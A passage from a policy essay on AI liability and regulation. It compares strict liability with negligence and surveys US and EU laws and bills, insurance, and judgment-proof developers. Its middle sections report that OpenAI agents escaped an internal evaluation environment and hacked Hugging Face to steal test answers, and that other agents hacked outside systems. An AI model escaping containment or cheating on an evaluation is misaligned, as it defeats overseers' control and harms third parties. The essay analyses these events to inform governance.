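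However, EP/EA only divides the money among plaintiffs. If a system causes a single kind of accident, EP equals EA and the developer pays the full amount, even if the accident has only a weak link to a catastrophe. Weil says elsewhere that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that cheap precautions against the accident would also reduce the larger risk. The formula does not impose that condition, so a court would need a separate test for it.

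Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger, and his formula addresses it in theory. If a developer cuts the chance of a warning accident from 2% to 1% but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the award doubles to $100 billion and the developer's expected bill stays at $1 billion. This stops working once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. If it can pay at most $100 billion, cutting the chance of an accident to 0.1% would lower its expected bill to $100 million, even though a catastrophe would be just as likely.

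Finally, somebody has to estimate N. Weil proposes that technical experts list specific routes to disaster and estimate, for each, the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. Expert witnesses could disagree widely. If one put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award in the example would be $500 billion or $5 billion. Weil answers that regulators need such an estimate too, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. But he wants the jury to assess the risk as it should have looked when the company trained or deployed the system, without raising the estimate because an accident followed. That removes much of the advantage, though the accident can still suggest which dangers to investigate.

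### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan rejects general strict liability even for harms that developers could easily pay for. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Under general strict liability, the developer would owe the victim compensation, even though it had only provided a good tutor. In another, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would make the original developer pay.

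He also expects such a rule to make models less useful. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $20 to the person asking, and the developer earns $1 from it. One user misuses the information and causes $5 million in harm, or $5 per answer. The answers do four times as much good as harm, but under strict liability the developer loses $4 on each, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court could find that answering was reasonable.

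Weil would have the government pay for these outside benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, so that victims don't in effect subsidize innovation. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect decisions about particular answers. A developer with a $1 billion grant would still lose $4 whenever its chatbot discussed a dose. Only a subsidy for that type of answer would help, and no agency is likely to administer thousands of such subsidies. This reply seems right for everyday information, although developers could recover part of the cost by charging users more, as Weil expects them to.

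But Weil's rule for abnormally dangerous activities is narrower than the one in these examples. It covers only harm from the activity's inherent danger, which should exclude most programming lessons. Ramakrishnan thinks the line would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid without human help would presumably count as abnormally dangerous. A model that finds weaknesses in complicated software might or might not, and the same skill helps defenders repair them. Once many models can do this, publishing another could prevent more attacks than it enables, but under strict liability the developer would get no credit for the attacks it prevented. This argument is much weaker when only one company has a dangerous capability, because attackers don't have it until the company releases the model.

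Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence courts ignore the decision to release a model. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts tolerate needless detours by drivers because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan doubts that jurors would be as tolerant of a company that released a model despite a serious risk that it would behave dangerously.

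Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did. He found none. The companies all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions. This is weak evidence so far, because many of the early suits concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, and developers have known precautions against that. The courts have yet to decide a case about the kind of failure that worries Weil, where no known precaution would have worked.

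Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety, the jury could infer carelessness from the behavior alone. Lior makes a similar point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), where she says that a court may infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data. In a stronger version of Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. That comes close to strict liability for the worst malfunctions, but a careful developer could still avoid liability. Ramakrishnan thinks this gives companies a better incentive when the possible harm exceeds their assets.

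Neither strict liability nor negligence gives developers enough reason to fund safety research that benefits everyone. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that such research is a public good, because one developer's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it and ideas are hard to keep secret. Suppose a discovery would cost $300 million and save each of five developers $100 million in damages. Together they would save $500 million, but none of them would fund the research alone. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. Strict liability still encourages this research somewhat more than negligence does, because each developer at least considers the $100 million it would save itself.

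### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), agents built on two OpenAI models, one unreleased, had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the agents had left the test environment to steal the test answers.

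Hugging Face was a bystander, and the harm did not come from anything OpenAI had sold to a customer. Product liability therefore doesn't cover the incident, because it applies to products that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan lists other cases it would miss. A criminal may steal a poorly guarded model, or a developer may lend one to an outside tester whose staff include a spy, or publish one for free without a commercial motive. Negligence can cover all of these cases because it rests on a general duty to take reasonable care. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities can cover them too, if a court accepts that testing a powerful agent is such an activity. Weil himself points out the gaps in product liability, so they don't count against his proposal.

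But Hugging Face might struggle to recover damages under either doctrine because the harm was digital. The test for an abnormally dangerous activity refers to physical harm, and negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take reasonable care that their agents don't do things that would be illegal for a person, such as hacking. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design takes a similar approach but does not require proof of carelessness.

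The incident also resembles Weil's near misses. The agents escaped their developer's control, which is how some of the feared catastrophes would begin, so a common cause is plausible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that by October, AI companies had disclosed several instances of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites. This supports Weil's assumption that warnings will be frequent, at least for agents that escape. It is weak evidence about catastrophes that begin with a stolen model or an engineered virus, which might come without any warning.

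Punitive damages would also require someone to sue, and a company that does business with AI developers may prefer a quiet settlement to years in court. State governments might step in. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

### Liability bills in the United States and Europe

Most liability bills stop well short of Weil's proposal. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on what Ramakrishnan calls "products liability principles". Plaintiffs would not have to argue over whether software is a product, which state courts have not settled. But a law based on product liability may not cover an AI agent that a company uses only internally.

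In October 2026 Hawley, a Republican, and the Democrat Chris Murphy responded to the hacking incidents with another bill. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). When Hawley announced his plans, he said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means disregarding a known risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that carelessly overlooked a hole in its test environment might owe nothing under such a standard. The bill's advantage for a victim like Hugging Face is that it deals with hacking directly.

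At a Senate hearing the day before, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call reports that he also saw a role for criminal law, but warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written with humans in mind.

States have mostly passed or proposed narrower measures. In California, a defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and people can sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan also cites a Michigan bill that would allow punitive damages when such chatbots harm minors, and a Florida bill with damages of up to $10,000 per violation. The companion chatbot measures mainly protect users. California's ban on the autonomy defense could also help people harmed by an AI they didn't use, but they would still have to prove the rest of their case.

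The European Union is about to apply a form of strict liability to AI across its whole market. Its revised Product Liability Directive includes AI systems and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. Victims still have to show a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive makes claims easier to prove by letting a court presume the defect or its link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

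The directive is weakest on the risks that concern Weil most. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defense. A developer might therefore owe nothing if its model misbehaved in a way no researcher could have foreseen. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

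The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that loses money when an AI agent breaks into its systems still has to rely on national law, and the rules on fault and financial loss differ by country.

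## The case for rules that apply before harm occurs

Liability requires someone who can sue and someone who can pay. Supporters of regulation in advance argue that the worst AI harms may leave neither. If criminals copy a model that can help design a bioweapon, no court can get the copies back, and no award can compensate the people an epidemic has killed. Developers therefore need a legal duty to look for such dangers and reduce them before anyone is hurt.

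### What lawsuits leave undone

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung made an early version of this case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They thought tort law was useful as a stopgap until Congress acted and as a supplement afterwards, but they would probably have chosen regulation if forced to pick one. Their reasons included the standard points that victims often can't trace a harm to a model and that a company can't pay more than it has.

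Supporters of advance rules also point to harms that few people could sue over. If a model floods an election with false stories, the whole country may be worse off, but hardly anyone has an injury or damaged property to sue over. A regulator can require precautions before the harm occurs, whether or not anyone would be able to sue.

Courts can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. By then, a developer that replaces its best model every few months could be many generations past the model in dispute. Most viable claims settle, which leaves other developers with no precedent to follow.

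The least familiar argument for rules in advance is that companies can misjudge their own products. Suppose five developers have equally risky models. Each release would earn $50 million and cause $80 million of expected harm, so none should go ahead. But the developers can only guess at the harm, and they guess $30 million, $60 million, $80 million, $100 million and $130 million. Even if all five expect to pay for any harm they cause, liability won't deter the developer that guessed $30 million, which most underestimated the harm. A rule that requires every developer to run the same tests doesn't depend on what each one believes about its own model.

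In September 2024, four months after that article, Ramakrishnan took a different position in the Wall Street Journal, under the headline *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*. He wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because the understanding of AI safety was still at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. His 2026 article defending negligence against strict liability ends by calling new regulatory institutions urgent. He explains the change in a footnote, saying that the dangerous capabilities "are now emerging". OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of a model called Mythos because it was so good at hacking. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July.

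Only half of his 2024 reasoning has changed, though. He says the understanding of AI safety is still nascent, so skeptics can still ask how lawmakers would know which precautions to require. His answer is to regulate the search for risks. Developers would have to investigate and reduce the dangers of their models, and independent experts or officials would have the power to check that they did so properly. In 2025 he and Dean Ball, who is otherwise wary of AI regulation, wrote that reducing uncertainty about the risks was arguably a regulator's chief task for now. Liability may even discourage developers from looking for risks, because whatever they find could become evidence against them.

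Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar shift. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early rules could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping the resulting reports would show what to regulate. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks had arrived and that binding rules should follow.

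### From publication to permission

"Regulation" can mean anything from posting a document online to asking the government's permission to release a model. The main instruments, from light to heavy, are:

| Instrument | What the developer does | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Writes, publishes and follows its own plan for severe risks | The public and an enforcement agency | A fine for having no plan or breaking it |
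| Incident report | Tells an agency about certain failures within hours or days | The agency, mostly from the developer's own account | A fine for a late or missing report |
| Independent audit | Opens its records to outsiders | The auditor | Public criticism, a fine or a referral to an agency |
| Testing before release | Looks for dangerous abilities, sometimes with government testers | The developer, an outside evaluator or the government | Extra safeguards or a delay, if the law requires them |
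| Power to block a release | Stops or restricts a model when ordered to | An agency, usually subject to the courts | Withdrawal of the model, and fines for disobeying |
| License | Gets permission before training or releasing a model | The licensing agency | No permission, no release |

Laws that use the same tool, such as an audit, can require very different things. An auditor may check only whether a developer followed its own plan, or also whether the plan was any good. If a law requires testing but gives no one the power to block a release, the developer is free to ignore the results.

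A developer can release a model under a blocking power unless an official objects in time, whereas licensing requires an official's approval before release, so a slow agency delays safe models along with dangerous ones. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks. No US statute requires a license for frontier models.

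### The laws so far

CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed and that the ones that passed largely mirror what leading companies already do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is relatively light. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on large developers. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased models and govern the internal use of those models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that their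 models later cause.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law requires an outside audit. Both bills at some stage required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement before the governors signed them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the only one of the three state laws that requires third-party audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the audits will begin in 2028.

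The state laws address catastrophes, which they typically define as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Florida shooting falls far below those thresholds, so Joshi would still have to rely on tort law.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million, an amount California could collect only by proving 300 violations.

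The US federal government has used the lightest and the heaviest instruments within weeks of each other. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government access to models before release. On June 12 his administration issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The article describes a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one. After seeing the government force a rival to withdraw two models, a developer will probably ask before releasing its own. But a licensing statute would normally set out which tests a model has to pass and how a developer can appeal. The administration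 was refusing to release information about its framework as of early November, according to The Information.

### What the first year has shown

The first accusation under SB 53 came quickly. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Whoever is right, the published framework gave outsiders a specific promise to compare with what the company did, and the law sets a fine for breaking it.

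The Hugging Face incident exposed a larger gap in SB 53, which did not apply to it, according to state officials cited by Mission Local. This is probably because the law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An annual audit might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but it could just as easily have missed it.

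OpenAI had opposed SB 53. A month after disclosing the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In Europe, the incident raised the question of whether the AI Act covers tests before release. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked outside systems, how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on the market but little over the more capable ones that developers are still testing.

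The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission. A test whose agents end up on another company's servers has arguably taken place in such conditions, though the drafters probably had planned field trials in mind rather than escapes. The Commission seems undeterred. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

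### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government most of the instruments in the table, but not licensing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published framework and an annual audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a government-licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records at any time. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

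The bill counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident without requiring an injury, which would close the gap in SB 53. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

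The bill's standard for the largest developers is weaker than it sounds. The verification organization would check whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that harm. The model passes without the safeguard, because $50 billion exceeds $10 billion. Under the Hand formula, the developer would be negligent for omitting the safeguard, because it costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. However, the bill's test does address whether the developer should release the model at all, which negligence courts tend to neglect. A better rule would include both tests.

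Congress may still change the FRONTIER Act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would let an official enforce reasonable care, the central idea of negligence law, before an accident.

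In Anthropic's proposal, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants mandatory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), developers would publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models would then publish a review of it. The options for a power to block include letting an agency fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first. Or it might be able to act only on listed violations,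 such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant risk by the developer or the evaluator, and not on its own opinion of the risk. Complying with the rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

Some of these options would restrict developers much less than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could generally release a model unless the agency found a violation. The framework, which predates the Hugging Face incident, also copies California's rule that developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

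Even so, it goes further than OpenAI's rival proposal, in which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes that comparison and warns that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including the organizations that would assess the models, does not exist yet. Anthropic admits something similar about independent evaluators.

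### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

A common objection is that the industry will capture its regulators, and there is already some evidence for this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. Large companies might also welcome costly rules that keep smaller rivals out, which is one reason the laws exempt small developers from the main duties.

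Capture can also happen without lobbying, because so many experts come from the industry. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organizations that test their models. Some probably still own shares in their old employers, and all of them need the developers' permission to see the models. A legal right of access would remove the pressure that comes from needing permission. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones to developers at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. But neither measure would provide experts with no ties to the industry. Van der Merwe and his coauthors therefore want to keep tort law as a backstop, since it is harder to lobby courts in fifty states than a single agency.

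Rules can also go out of date. Most of these laws identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved every year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below the threshold despite being just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. That protects small developers from an overreaching agency, but it also prevents the agency from correcting a threshold that is too high, which is the more dangerous mistake. Anthropic would set the initial threshold at 10²⁵ operations and have an agency review the criteria every year, perhaps moving to a test of what models can do.

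Others worry that developers will comply with the rules without making their systems safer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that under the FRONTIER Act only the very largest developers would face a check on whether their safety practices are adequate. For the tier below, auditors would check only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass by doing only that. Fines for broken promises make this worse, because they give every developer a reason to keep its promises vague. To address this, the bill would have officials set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which again raises the question of whether officials know enough to set them. Industry critics, by contrast, objected that the audits in the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the bill, were too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's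 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The most practical objection is that nobody will be in place to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists what a new under secretary of commerce would have to do within 180 days of the bill's passage, including writing minimum standards for safety frameworks and rules for licensing the verification organizations. The bill creates the position in one line of its definitions, with no budget or special hiring powers. The earlier draft gave similar work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office, and authorized $100 million a year for it, along with higher pay for technical experts.

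Congress could fix this by restoring the money. A House committee has separately advanced a bill that would write the existing center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Private verification organizations would take over some of the work, but an agency without experts can't easily tell a good verifier from a bad one. Understaffing would matter less for published frameworks, which journalists and watchdogs can read, than for emergency orders, which require someone in government to understand the danger in time.

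### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule can also do harm by falling on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist brings the technology to an initial level of safety, and the specialist raises it to a final level. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

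In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to final safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds:

Generalist's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company.

Suppose r is 2, both cost terms are 1, and the companies have agreed to split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.5 units of safety to whatever it receives, because adding more would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist contributes 0.5 for the same reason. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

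Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the 1.0 that the market already delivers. The generalist then stops spending on safety altogether, because the rule forces the specialist to reach 0.9 by itself. Without the rule, a specialist that received a model with no safety work would stop at 0.5. The generalist now earns 0.9, more than the 0.75 it would otherwise earn, while final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and the specialist is left with a profit of 0.09.

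The same arithmetic gives the results of other rules:

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict minimum for the specialist alone raises safety, but the generalist contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. Each company normally underinvests in safety because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue. Suitable minimums for both commit them to doing more, so safety rises and both earn more than they would without regulation.

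Laufer and colleagues find the same backfiring in a wide range of other cases where, without regulation, the generalist would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their simulations, with a generalist and three specialists, a minimum safety level for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three uses. Adding a minimum for the generalist prevented this.

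Tsoy's model of the same kind of supply chain has no such effect, because its firms do more when the provider does less. In the backfiring model, the specialist adds a fixed amount and doesn't do more unless a rule forces it to. Which model is more realistic depends on how easily a specialist can replace the developer's work. A hospital software company can probably add its own filter for bad medical advice, but it would struggle to remove a tendency to deceive that the AI model acquired in training, if it could detect one at all.

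Neither model includes harm to outsiders, and both assume perfect enforcement. Still, the backfiring result is a problem for those who want to regulate only the uses of AI and not its developers. It also bears on the FRONTIER Act, which would impose federal duties on developers for catastrophic risks and let states keep regulating deployers. For an ordinary danger such as bad medical advice, a state could then set a weak standard for the company that runs the chatbot while no safety regulation applied to the company that trained the AI. Under the assumptions behind the backfiring result, this arrangement could reduce safety.

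## Harms larger than a developer can pay, and the role of insurance

If a model helps cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, its developer can pay for only part of the damage. This leaves victims uncompensated and weakens the developer's reason to prevent the catastrophe. Shavell (1986) modeled the second effect mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Let W be what the developer has to lose, H the harm from a catastrophe, and p the yearly probability of that catastrophe. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay p × min(W, H) a year. When H is below W, this equals the expected harm, pH, so the incentive is right. When H exceeds W, the expected payment stays at pW however large the harm becomes.

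Suppose W is $900 billion, a little above OpenAI's valuation in March 2026, and a precaution would halve the yearly risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe:

| Yearly risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | $5 billion | $900 million |
| 0.05% | $2.5 billion | $450 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $2.5 billion | $450 million |

If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, society gains $1.5 billion on balance, but the developer loses $550 million. It will skip the precaution unless it has at least $2 trillion to lose.

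More generally, the developer chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)W. It stops when another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar. At that point another dollar would still save society H/W dollars, or about $5.60 in this example. Shavell shows that firms with very little to lose take no care, and that care rises with their assets. Firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause also do too much of a dangerous activity. A release that earns $2 billion a year and causes $5 billion of expected harm should not go ahead, but it looks profitable to a developer that expects to pay $900 million.

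A company's valuation is a high estimate of W, since victims could collect much less after a disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that AI startups consist largely of software, know-how and employees who can leave. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, which did not fund the research.) Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, that many startups could not, and that it was hard to tell whether OpenAI could. OpenAI's valuation has nearly tripled since then. So the judgment-proof problem mostly concerns smaller companies when an accident costs billions, but it extends to nearly every company in a $5 trillion catastrophe.

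### How far negligence helps

Under strict liability, the precaution in the example only halves the chance that the developer will have to pay. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the liability altogether if the court counts it as part of due care. A careless developer then expects to pay $900 million and a careful one expects to pay nothing, so the precaution is worth $900 million to the developer instead of $450 million. The developer would take a precaution costing $700 million under negligence but not under strict liability, and would refuse one costing $1 billion under either rule. Shavell finds more generally that, under negligence, some firms take due care even when their assets are less than the harm, but firms with too few assets remain careless.

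Ramakrishnan uses this point against strict liability. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is also more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would ruin it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then tell its executives that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy, which they could not do under strict liability.

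All this depends on courts correctly judging whether a developer was careful. Suppose a court wrongly blames a careful developer 30% of the time and wrongly clears a careless one 30% of the time. The careless developer now expects to pay $630 million, and the careful one $135 million. Taking the precaution therefore saves the developer $495 million in expected liability, only slightly more than under strict liability, so the developer again refuses to spend $700 million on it. Errors on this scale seem plausible after an unprecedented disaster, since the jury would have no similar case for comparison and would know that whatever the developer did had failed. Ramakrishnan himself calls the problem "still severe" under negligence, citing court errors, legal costs and uncertainty about the law.

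### Gambling to avoid ruin

A developer's incentives can get worse after a disaster. Lawsuits take years, and Ramakrishnan worries that in the meantime a developer expecting a ruinous judgment would "gamble for resurrection", taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion and expects to owe $80 billion. If it waits for the judgment, the victims get $50 billion and the owners get nothing. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 20% chance of gaining $60 billion and an 80% chance of losing $30 billion. On average this gamble loses $12 billion. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $30 billion after paying the victims in full, so their expected gain is $6 billion. The victims' expected payment falls from $50 billion to $32 billion. If the new model also injures somebody else, the owners have nothing left to pay that person.

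Ramakrishnan suggests that negligence liability may slightly reduce the temptation to gamble, since further recklessness could turn the jury against the company. He also wants legislatures to consider making directors and officers personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent experts to look for the risk. Trout describes the threat of insolvency as having the opposite effect, with a firm that wants to survive taking more care as the threat grows. The two claims are compatible, because fear of ruin encourages care while the firm can still avoid ruin, and the gambling starts once ruin looks likely anyway. No leading AI developer has yet faced a judgment large enough to test this.

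### Evidence from polluting industries

The best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from industries that pollute. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies oil and gas producers in Texas. In 2001, the state began to require bonds, which are financial guarantees, for environmental damage that a producer might be unable to pay for. Private companies sold the bonds and set prices according to a producer's finances and safety record. The paper compares small producers, which had often been able to escape such costs through bankruptcy, with large ones that could already pay.

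*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers in the two years after the change and stayed nearly the same among large ones. Part of the improvement came from firms leaving. Many small drillers cut production, those with the worst records quit, and larger firms with better records took over most of the output. A 2014 draft of Boomhower's paper estimated that about 6% of producers left immediately.

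Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the opposite change, in which companies gained protection from liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some lower courts already protected parents this way, so the ruling changed the law for only some subsidiaries. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The researchers attribute the rise to lower spending on pollution control, because changes in production did not explain it.

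Companies can also move dangerous work to firms that are too small to be worth suing. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, found that between 1967 and 1980 the number of small firms grew faster in industries where workers were more exposed to hazardous substances. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20%. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two studies, because hazardous industries may have differed from safe ones in other ways that favored small firms.

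The Texas result applies most directly to small AI companies, such as a startup that adapts a free model to run other firms' computer systems. The largest developers resemble the large drillers when an accident costs a few billion dollars, so a bond would probably change little. A $5 trillion catastrophe would put them in the position of the small drillers, but nobody could sell them a bond that large.

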